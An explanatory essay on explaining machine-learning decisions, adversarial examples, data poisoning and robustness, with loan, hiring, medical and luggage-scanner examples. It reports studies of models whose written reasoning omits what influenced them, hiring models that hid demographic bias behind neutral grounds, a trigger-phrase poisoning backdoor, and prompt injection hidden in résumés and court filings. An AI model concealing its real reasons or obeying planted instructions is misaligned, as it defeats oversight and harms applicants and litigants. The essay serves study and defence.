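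**A counterfactual explanation** states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. If x is the applicant's data and f the network, the task is to find the x′ closest to x for which f(x′) ≤ 30. Suppose the LIME formula matches the network exactly in this range. The applicant's risk must fall by 4 points. Owing $5,000 less would be enough (5 × 0.8 = 4), and so would earning $8,000 more (8 × 0.5 = 4).

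Which change is smaller depends on how the analyst measures distance. In dollars, the debt reduction is smaller. But if incomes typically differ between borrowers by $20,000 and debts by $10,000, the analyst might divide each change by those amounts. The raise then counts as 0.4 and the debt reduction as 0.5, so the explanation would be that she needs to earn more. If the analyst instead added the squares of the dollar changes, the smallest change would combine about $3,600 less debt with about $2,250 more income.

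None of these measures reflects what this applicant would find easy. Rudin similarly objects that the minimal change may differ from one person to another, and that a counterfactual cannot account for facts outside the database. The applicant might have savings that could clear the debt tomorrow, or be unable to work longer hours because she cares for a parent. Still, a counterfactual gives her something she can act on without understanding the network, and it is close to what the EU Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* might be enough.

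### Why the methods disagree

The methods all describe the same network correctly, but their explanations of this refusal seem to conflict. SHAP, which compares the applicant with other borrowers, attributes the refusal mostly to income. LIME, which describes the effect of small changes to her figures, gives a dollar of debt more weight than a dollar of income. The counterfactual measured in dollars, which finds a route to approval, changes only debt. If the bank tells her only that "debt was the main factor", she cannot tell which of these it means, and a bank could pick whichever method gave the most convenient answer.

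Explanations can also be wrong. Rudin points out that an explanation that always matched the black box would make the black box unnecessary, so a simpler one must sometimes differ from it. If it agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases. Rudin concludes that nobody can trust the explanation or the black box. That conclusion is too strong for a regulator studying general trends, who can accept a known error rate, but the errors are a serious problem for the applicant, who cannot tell whether hers is one of those cases.

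Even a model that matches every output of a black box may not show how the black box works. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. A second model that used race might reproduce its predictions well, and someone might then explain a prediction by saying that the defendant is black, although the original model never used race. Rudin accuses ProPublica of this mistake, because its reporters fitted a formula that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Her objection does not affect ProPublica's count of wrong flags, which required no assumption about how COMPAS works.

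Confusion also arises because many models may fit the same data almost equally well. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* therefore estimates the importance of race and five other inputs across 350 nearly optimal models of the Broward data, rather than in a single model. This suits a researcher who wants to know whether race helps predict reoffending, but a defendant wants to know about the particular model that scored her.

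An explanation of an image model's output may be accurate and still leave out most of how the model reached it. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most affect the output. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps show which parts of the photograph the network used, but not how those parts could indicate a dog.

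### What language models write about their reasons

A language model can explain its answers in plain English, but reading these explanations does not replace the methods above. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because this text feeds into the answer, it is more likely to reflect the model's reasons than an explanation requested afterwards. It can still omit a factor that changed the answer.

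*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models disclose what influenced their answers. The models were given multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

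Newer models may reveal even less, because a model that can do more of its reasoning internally has less need to write it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

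### A hiring test in which the reasons looked clean

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) contains the closest test of written reasons in decisions about people. Karvonen and Marks gave language models real résumés from people in information technology and asked whether to interview each candidate. Pairs of applications differed only in signs of race or sex, such as the name. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

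In the simple version of the test, the instructions worked. The four open models, whose weights anyone can download, selected Black and White candidates for interviews at rates less than 2 percentage points apart. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for the open model Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points. The largest gap across all the models and settings was 12 points. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Gao, Jiang and Yan found gaps in the same direction in most newer models.

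The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the racial gaps, but gaps of similar size remained when they removed it from the prompts given to three commercial models. Those models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when they wrote out their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that condition because the newer model rejected almost everyone. An employer who tested one prompt and found no bias could introduce it by adding a sentence about selectivity.

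Karvonen and Marks then searched the written reasoning for mentions of race or sex, using keywords and a review by GPT-4o. They found none, even in conditions with a statistically significant gap. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. For 63 résumés, changing the demographic signal reversed the decision. The model's reasoning for these decisions never mentioned that signal and gave neutral-sounding grounds instead.

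The neutral grounds could have been true. A candidate's experience may well have counted, with race or sex deciding a close case. But neither a rejected candidate who read the reasoning nor a manager who checked it would have found anything to object to. The paired applications revealed the bias because only the demographic signal differed between them.

Removing names would not have been enough. In another test, the researchers anonymised the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni technology network. The open models favoured candidates linked to two historically Black colleges, Howard University and Morehouse College, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. Colleges differ in more than race, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the models inferred race.

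Stronger evidence came from editing the models internally. As a language model processes text, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for otherwise similar texts about White people, then subtracted one average from the other, adjusting for how much each number normally varies. The result is a direction in the space of activations that tracks race. They found a direction for sex in the same way.

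While the model read a résumé, the intervention moved its activations to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. If v is an activation, u is the direction (with length 1) and b is the midpoint along it, the new activation is v − (v·u − b)u. For example, if texts about one group average 5 along the direction and texts about the other average 1, every résumé's value along it is set to 3. The later layers then receive the same value whatever the candidate's race, at least along that direction.

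The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1. It also reduced the college gap, even though the directions came from separate, artificial texts that did not involve colleges. This suggests that race was behind much of that gap. The overall share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 percent in settings without bias. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than half a point for two models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two versions of Gemma 3.

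This is better evidence than written reasoning because it comes from changing the suspected cause and observing the effect. The method is limited as a remedy because it requires access to a model's activations. The researchers therefore tried it only on the open models, and an employer who rents a commercial model would need the developer's help. The study covered only Black and White candidates and only men and women, and most prompts lacked a detailed job description. The edit also doesn't explain why the models preferred the candidates they did.

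### How well researchers can read a network

Editing one direction requires knowing what to look for. The larger aim of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, has been to break the whole network into understandable pieces and describe how they work together. If it succeeded, an auditor could look for the cause of a refusal without first having to guess it.

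The largest AI companies have moved away from that goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how their team at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. A year later, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work within 6 to 18 months, partly because of worry that models' written reasoning will become less informative, and partly because investigators increasingly need to find out why a model misbehaved, a narrower task than explaining everything it does.

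*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of the newer tools, which translates a language model's activations into text. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Both are trained to improve the reconstruction, which discourages descriptions that leave out too much. The descriptions have included a user's sex or occupation, inferred from context, and Claude Opus 4.6's unstated belief that it was being tested.

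Such a tool might show that a hiring model had inferred an applicant's race from her college, but not that race affected the decision, because a network can represent a fact without using it. The tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that turn activations into text, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

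Other researchers think the larger ambition is within reach. For years the main obstacle seemed to be that a single neuron, the basic unit of a network, responds to many unrelated things. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence for this. He estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function and about 7 percent have two related ones, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons in an older model interpretable, but it used a different method. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis based on preliminary audits. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that people can describe neurons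 concisely and predict when they will respond.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates a model's neurons and what they contribute to its output. One neuron promotes the word "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its contribution is the same in both cases, although studying only the subjects that activate it would suggest two separate functions. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose.

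Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, there might be too many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active for each token, a word or part of a word, to predict text almost as well as the full model. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These counts are for predicting text in general. A decision to refuse one loan might depend on far fewer neurons, which an auditor could test by switching off all the others and checking whether the model still refused.

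## What an adversarial attack is and why models fall for it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a model gives the wrong output. Almost the same search that produces a counterfactual explanation can produce one, but the two differ in whether the correct answer changes. An applicant who pays off $5,000 of debt becomes a safer borrower, so the model should lower its estimate of her risk. A photograph of a panda still shows a panda after someone has changed every pixel by an amount too small to see, so a model that now labels it a gibbon is wrong.

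### The parts of an attack

A full description of an adversarial attack includes the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the system and what the attacker can change. *Evaluating the Vulnerabilities in ML systems in terms of adversarial attacks* (2023) divides goals into targeted and non-targeted. A smuggler who will accept any label except "weapon" from the luggage scanner makes a non-targeted attack, while one who needs it to report "hairdryer" makes a targeted attack. A non-targeted attack on a model with a thousand labels may achieve little, since the model may only confuse one breed of dog with a similar one.

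An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how each change to the input would affect the output. More often the system is a black box, and the attacker can only submit inputs and see the results. This gives the system only limited protection, because the attacker can train a substitute model, work out an attack on it and try the same attack on the real system.

In research on images, the limit on an attacker is usually a cap, written ε, on how much each pixel may change. The smuggler can change only the contents of his bag, not the scanner's image file, and what he packs has to fool the scanner from whatever angle it is seen. A model may withstand invisible changes to every pixel and still fail when someone sticks tape on the object. A claim that a model is robust, meaning that its output stays correct under attack, therefore means little without a stated limit.

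Most wrong outputs occur without an attack. A scanner may make an ordinary error, such as missing a knife that lies edge-on. Dust on the detector may add random noise to the picture. Circumstances may also change, as when an airport starts accepting ski bags that were absent from the training data. Nobody chose these inputs to cause a mistake, so testers can estimate how often such mistakes will occur by scanning a sample of everyday bags. Sampling cannot predict how often an attack will succeed, because a smuggler who finds the one arrangement in a million that hides a pistol can use it every time.

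Attacks on inputs leave the model unchanged, whereas data poisoning corrupts the data from which a model learns, so the model changes and may go on making mistakes about people who have nothing to do with the attacker. Spam filters are vulnerable to both. By 2004 spammers were adding innocent words to their messages to get them past filters, which is an attack on inputs. A spammer who opens many accounts and marks spam as legitimate poisons any filter that learns from those marks.

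Poisoning can take little data. In 2025, researchers at the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models of several sizes on text that included 250 poisoned documents. Every model learned to produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, even the largest, for which the documents made up only about 0.00016 percent of the training text. The researchers did not establish whether the effect would survive the further training developers give a model before release.

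### How small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that even a simple model can be vulnerable. Suppose a model has 1,000 inputs, each between 0 and 1. It multiplies each input by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, adds the results to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). If one set of inputs has a score of −0.5, the probability is 38 percent.

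An attacker now raises every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every input with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the score, so a thousand of them add 1.0. The score becomes 0.5 and the probability 62 percent, which flips the model's answer even though no input has moved by more than a hundredth of its range.

If the attacker instead tosses a coin to decide whether each input goes up or down, most of the changes cancel out. The typical shift is 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03, which moves the probability by less than one percentage point.

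In general, the directed attack shifts the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs, while the effect of random changes grows only with the square root of n. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. With the same weights and the same ε, the directed attack would shift its score by about 150, and random changes would shift it by about 0.4. With ten inputs, the attack would shift the score by only 0.01, so imperceptible changes to a short application form have far less effect, although an applicant can still lie about a figure.

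Goodfellow and colleagues tested the reasoning on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6 percent of the unaltered digits, but 99 percent after a directed change of 0.25 to each pixel's value, on a scale from 0 to 1. People could still read the altered digits easily.

### From image files to road signs

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had found the problem in neural networks a year earlier and introduced the term "adversarial examples". For a picture x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the network label x + r as l. They succeeded with every picture they tried, and got one well-known network to label a variety of photographs "ostrich".

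When researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified 51 percent correctly. Changes designed to mislead the network reduced its accuracy to zero, though they were only about one-sixteenth as large. The altered pictures often worked on other networks too. One set made for a particular network caused a second network to misclassify 20.3 percent of the pictures, though the second network made no errors under somewhat larger random noise. This transfer between models allows an attacker to practise on a substitute.

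The method of Szegedy and colleagues was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the error that training tries to reduce. The gradient ∇ₓJ measures how quickly the error would rise as each pixel got brighter. The sign function keeps only whether each value is positive or negative, so every pixel changes by exactly ε in the direction that increases the error. The attacker uses the same kind of calculation as training, but adjusts the picture instead of the weights.

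With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, this method made GoogLeNet, an advanced image network of the time, classify the panda as a gibbon. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, gives the network's confidence in that label as 99.3 percent.

Researchers soon attacked physical objects too. Buckner describes a 2017 experiment in which Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign, in one case disguised as graffiti, and got a classifier to mistake it for a different sign. The altered signs fooled the classifier from several angles and distances, which is much harder to achieve than fooling it with an altered image file. How much an attack matters in practice depends partly on whether the attacker has easier options. Nick Frosst, then a researcher at Google Brain, pointed out that anyone who wants a self-driving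 car to miss a stop sign can more easily take the sign down.

### Rival explanations

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, not because their calculations are so irregular, as researchers first suspected. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Small changes to an input therefore add up, they reasoned, much as they do in the model with 1,000 inputs. As evidence, they cited the success of their formula, which treats the network as linear. It caused errors on 89.4 percent of pictures in one network for handwritten digits.

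*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that networks are nearly linear close to a picture, and found that they are less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. This is evidence against taking the assumption literally. Thousands of small changes could still add up to a large effect, since a curved function may also respond to all of them at once.

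Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, which means it tends to point to the right label. A useful feature is robust if this average stays above zero even after an attacker has changed the picture in the most damaging way allowed, but some useful features are not robust.

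In a hypothetical example, a model has to tell cats from dogs. Ear shape gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, and no invisible change can alter it. The model can also use 1,000 faint, independent textures. Each averages 0.005 in cats and −0.005 in dogs, but with a standard deviation of 0.07, it is right only 53 percent of the time on its own. The sum of the textures averages 5 in cats and −5 in dogs and is right about 99 percent of the time, so training for accuracy alone rewards the model for using them. But an attacker who can shift each texture by 0.01 can move its average to −0.005 in cats and 0.005 in dogs, and the sum is then right only about 1 percent of the time.

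Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real networks use such patterns by altering the training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each picture, they picked a class at random, changed the pixels invisibly until an ordinary network assigned the picture to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the collection seemed full of mistakes, such as dogs labelled "cat". They then trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. The new network was right 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for a network trained on the original pictures.

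In that version, a little information about the visible shapes could have leaked into the labels. The researchers therefore ran another in which every picture of a given class received the same wrong label, so learning from visible shapes would lead a network to the wrong answer. A network trained this way still scored 43.7 percent. It can only have learned from the invisible changes, so those changes must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs. This would explain why attacks transfer, since networks trained on similar pictures will pick up similar patterns.

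Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every adversarial example works this way. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separated those that do from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a quirk of one network. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points. If an altered picture also changed the copies' outputs, it had probably exploited a pattern in the data. Slight random cropping, rotation and recolouring defeated most bugs. The attacked network then correctly labelled 85.7 percent of pictures designed not to fool other networks, compared with 4.5 percent of ordinary adversarial examples. Bugs were common when the attacker could make only very small changes, but examples that exploited data patterns increasingly replaced them as the limit rose.

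Crawford and colleagues weakened another piece of evidence from 2019. Ilyas and colleagues had tried to remove the fragile patterns from pictures, and reported that ordinary training on the cleaned pictures produced a more robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, a network trained this way was only 2.0 percent accurate under attack, compared with 61.6 percent for one trained specifically to resist attacks. They found that the cleaned pictures still contained fragile patterns.

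A more recent explanation attributes models' vulnerability to how they store what they have learned. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. For example, an image classifier may compute 1,000 class scores from only 512 numbers, as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out. When two features overlap, activating one also slightly activates the other. An ordinary picture activates few features at once, so this interference stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many features that each add to the activation of the feature the attacker wants.

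In small artificial networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that more overlap between features generally made a network more vulnerable, and that training against attacks reduced the overlap. Their evidence from a real image network is weaker because they could measure overlap only indirectly and could not vary it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this account to that of Ilyas and colleagues. It reports that the features a network drops when trained against attacks interfere more than those it keeps.

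Gorton and Lewis say that researchers have reached no consensus on the mechanism. The explanations may conflict less than their titles suggest, since a network could learn faint patterns from the data, store them so that they overlap, and add up their effects almost linearly. The relabelling experiment is the best evidence, because it isolates the suspected cause and shows that a network can learn from it. But that cause cannot explain every adversarial example, because some are bugs.

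### Errors or real features

A network is not obviously wrong to use a pattern that people cannot see if the pattern helps it classify new photographs correctly. Buckner argues that the debate has treated such patterns as either signal or noise, and that it needs a third category, which he calls an artifact. A lens flare, for example, helps to predict where the sun was, so it is not noise. But it comes from the lens as much as from the scene, and someone who took it for an object in the sky would be mistaken. The patterns that networks use might similarly be by-products of how networks process pictures.

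Buckner also warns against dismissing a pattern just because people cannot perceive it. Many birds have an extra type of colour-sensing cell and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to most people. Those contrasts are real, and a biologist who ignored them would misunderstand the birds' courtship.

Some of the patterns may be more familiar than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the changes that different networks produced for the same picture, which removed much of the noise and revealed recognisable shapes, including a frog. By contrast, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes that truly useful patterns should support good general-purpose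 learning on their own, and concludes that these patterns are not real features in that sense.

Buckner suggests two practical tests, which are whether very different learning methods find the same pattern and whether changing the pattern changes the outcome. Cycling through a certain forest in Germany in sunshine reliably gave Buckner a visual migraine. The migraine predicted the forest perfectly, but stopping it with a pill would not have changed the trees. The link between asthma and survival in Caruana's pneumonia records has a similar weakness, since it held only while asthmatic patients received intensive care.

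Buckner thinks that whether a pattern counts as an artifact also depends on the purpose, and he notes that an artificially generated picture often has no true label. The luggage scanner is an easier case because the bag either contains a pistol or does not. A texture may be a good sign of hairdryers in ordinary luggage, but it no longer indicates anything once a smuggler has put it there deliberately. Even a real feature can therefore be unreliable when someone has a motive to fake it.

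### Training against attacks, and its price

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while it learns. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) stated it as a minimax problem, with one optimisation inside another:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no part of δ exceeds ε

The inner problem is to find the change δ, within the limit, that makes the error on a picture as large as possible. The outer problem is to adjust the weights θ to reduce that worst-case error. A training program alternates between the two, attacking the current model, updating the weights using the altered pictures, then attacking the updated model. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so programs approximate the solution with a few gradient steps, which makes training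 take considerably more computation.

For the linear model, the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst change moves the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which is 0.01 × 100 = 1.0 in the example with 1,000 inputs. Each weight therefore lets an attacker move the score further, and training keeps it only if it improves the predictions enough to make up for that. In the cat and dog example, the textures don't help enough, so the model relies on the ears. It is right 90 percent of the time with or without an attack, whereas a model that uses the textures is right 99 percent of the time without an attack and 1 percent of the time under attack.

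In an early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits, adversarial training cut the error under attack from 89.4 to 17.9 percent and slightly reduced the error on normal digits. On harder tasks, it lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones of the same or a closely related design. The table gives average percentages for the three image collections in which the attacker could change every pixel by up to ε. The last column shows the loss in accuracy on unaltered images, in percentage points.

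| Pictures | Limit ε | Models | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Loss against ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 |

When Bunzel kept only the comparisons between identical designs, the loss on CIFAR-100 fell to 14.0 points and the other losses barely changed. The averages include models from as early as 2018, and the best recent ones do better. But the defence still lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and helps only when someone attacks. That tradeoff is not worthwhile for a program that sorts holiday photographs, but it may be for a luggage scanner.

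A model does not always have to trade accuracy for robustness. Ilyas and colleagues describe artificial data on which a model can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training does not find that model.

### How robust models are now

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures robustness on CIFAR-10 by attacking each model with a standard set of methods that can change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 3 percent of its range. As of April 2026, an ordinary network on the list classified 94.78 percent of unaltered pictures correctly and none of the attacked ones. The 2017 method reached 44.04 percent under attack. The record was 73.71 percent, set by a model published in 2024 that also classified 93.68 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, but that model is much larger than the ordinary network and its developers trained it on 300 million extra synthetic pictures.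 With 100 classes instead of 10, the best result under attack was 42.66 percent.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which describes the record model, predicts that more computing power will bring further gains but never a perfect score, partly because the test itself is flawed. When shown the altered pictures that the model got wrong, people misclassified many of them too. In pictures this small, a change within the limit can sometimes make the subject unrecognizable.

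Claims of robustness have often been exaggerated. Croce and Hein assembled the standard set of attacks in 2020 and used it to retest more than 50 defended models. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), the published robustness figures for most of these models were more than ten percentage points too high. RobustBench lists one defence that has 91.03 percent accuracy on unaltered pictures and 0.00 percent under attack. Another scored 18.50 percent against the standard attacks, but a stronger attack reduced this to 7.40 percent. Because a new attack may succeed where earlier ones failed, published figures are best read as upper limits.

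Robust models also do not necessarily classify pictures as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four of the most robust ImageNet models, which scored between 42 and 62 percent under attack and between 71 and 80 percent without. They generated 1,008 pictures on which two of the models confidently disagreed (for example, one classified a picture as a lion and the other as a golden retriever) and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each model matched people's choices about half the time.

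That figure is less damning than it seems because the two models always disagreed. Exactly one of them matched each person's choice, so their average had to be 50 percent. A better comparison comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time. This gap means that a high robustness score does not guarantee that a person would understand the model's remaining mistakes.

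Large commercial models that accept both pictures and text remain easy to mislead. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, made nearly invisible changes to pictures using only open models that they could inspect, then submitted the pictures to ten commercial models. On average, 77.1 percent of the attacks made the model describe what the attackers had chosen instead of what the picture showed. The rate was 77.2 percent for GPT-5.4 and 80.9 percent for Gemini 3.1. Having the models reason for longer did not reliably protect them and sometimes made them easier to fool. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. The companies have since released newer models, which may do better, but the models tested were already far more capable than GoogLeNet and could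 still be fooled.

### Attacks through text

Language models can also be attacked in ordinary language. A model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents it has to read as one stream of text. Developers train models to prioritize the developer's instructions, but nothing in the stream guarantees that they will. Someone can therefore place an instruction in a web page, an email or a résumé, and the model may follow it even though it was only supposed to read the document. Researchers call this prompt injection. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to break its developer's rules.

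The attacker may want to change a summary, extract private information or, if the model can send messages or run programs, make it do something its user never asked for. Attackers usually know little about the model's weights and do not need to. The main difference from attacks on pictures is that the size of the change is hard to limit. Researchers can cap the change to each pixel, but text has no equivalent cap, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. They therefore tend to measure robustness by how many attempts from a particular collection succeed, which is weak evidence of how the model would handle new ones.

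The inserted words may be legible, so theories about invisible patterns do not explain much here either. The model can process the words correctly as language and still attribute them to the wrong source. If an application form ended with an order to the clerk handling it, the clerk would know that the applicant had written the order and had no right to give it.

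## Who attacks decisions about people, and who is wronged

If a screening model acts on instructions hidden in a résumé, the applicant who hid them moves up the list, pushing down someone who followed the rules. Engineers usually treat this weakness as a security fault. Whether the employer has also wronged anyone by using the model depends on who is harmed and what they could have done about it.

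### What the deployer owes

The argument that vulnerability is an ethical matter starts from three claims: people other than the deployer bear the consequences of a successful attack, they cannot protect themselves, and the deployer chose the system knowing it was vulnerable. Anyone who knowingly exposes others to a serious risk they cannot avoid owes them reasonable protection. A deployer that provides none therefore wrongs them, even though someone else carries out the attack.

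The claim about consequences does not always hold. A borrower who tricks a bank's model into approving a loan he will never repay mainly harms the bank. Other people suffer only if the bank covers its losses by charging more or refusing more applicants. Fooling the luggage scanner, by contrast, endangers passengers directly.

People usually cannot protect themselves. A passenger cannot inspect other people's bags, and a job applicant cannot read her rivals' résumés or choose the employer's software. A patient can sometimes ask for a second opinion, but only if something makes her doubt the first.

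The claim about knowledge is the weakest. By 2026, any company that builds a hiring product on a language model ought to know about hidden instructions. A small clinic that relies on a vendor's assurances about diagnostic software may not know how easily someone could manipulate it, and much of the responsibility then passes to the vendor. Knowing of a weakness is also not enough to put a deployer at fault, because human decision-makers have weaknesses too. Some clerks take bribes, and some doctors inflate bills. A deployer is at fault if it accepts more risk than it needs to or skips precautions it could afford. But software can spread the damage further, since a bribed clerk corrupts only the files he handles, while a trick that works on one employer's model may work on every employer that uses the same model.

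An attacker who acted freely and meant to cheat is to blame, but the deployer can also be to blame. If a hotel hands out room keys without asking for names and a thief robs a guest, the thief is guilty and the guest still has a complaint against the hotel. A deployer is not to blame for the attack if it tested its system, had people check doubtful cases and was beaten by a method nobody had seen before, though it should still correct the decision.

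### Attacks on another person's case

In August 2026, Techdirt reported that a plaintiff without a lawyer had hidden instructions for AI systems in court filings and, when caught, had hidden more. If the court had used such a system to summarise the filings, the plaintiff would have wronged the defendant. The Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel had warned of this a year earlier, because a program that summarises a brief reads all the text in the file, including text the judge cannot see. Lawyers who tried the trick on several models found that only some flagged the hidden text.

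A defendant has more protection than most victims of an attack because her lawyer receives the same file and can search it for hidden text. A job applicant never sees the documents her competitors submit.

### Insiders with something to gain

The people who run or pay for a system may also want it to be wrong. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, trained three models to recognise diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma in medical images. The models correctly classified 91.0, 94.9 and 87.6 percent of unaltered images, respectively. Invisible changes calculated with full access to each model reduced its accuracy to zero. Changes calculated on a substitute model still reduced accuracy to 0.01, 15.1 and 37.9 percent.

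Finlayson and colleagues are mainly concerned with motive. American insurers pay doctors according to the codes they record for diagnoses and treatments, and some doctors and hospitals choose whichever codes pay most, a practice called upcoding. The researchers expect insurers to respond by requiring software to confirm a diagnosis before they pay. A dermatologist paid for each operation could then alter photographs so that the software always finds surgery necessary. The motive is real, since a court sentenced one Florida dermatologist to 22 years in prison after more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. An insurer that had to pay for eye surgery whenever the software found disease could alter the images of mild cases so that the software found none. A company testing a cancer drug could alter scans to make the treatment appear to work.

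In each case, patients could be harmed without ever seeing the altered image. One might have an unnecessary operation, another might lose her sight because she did not get an operation she needed, and others might take a drug that does not work.

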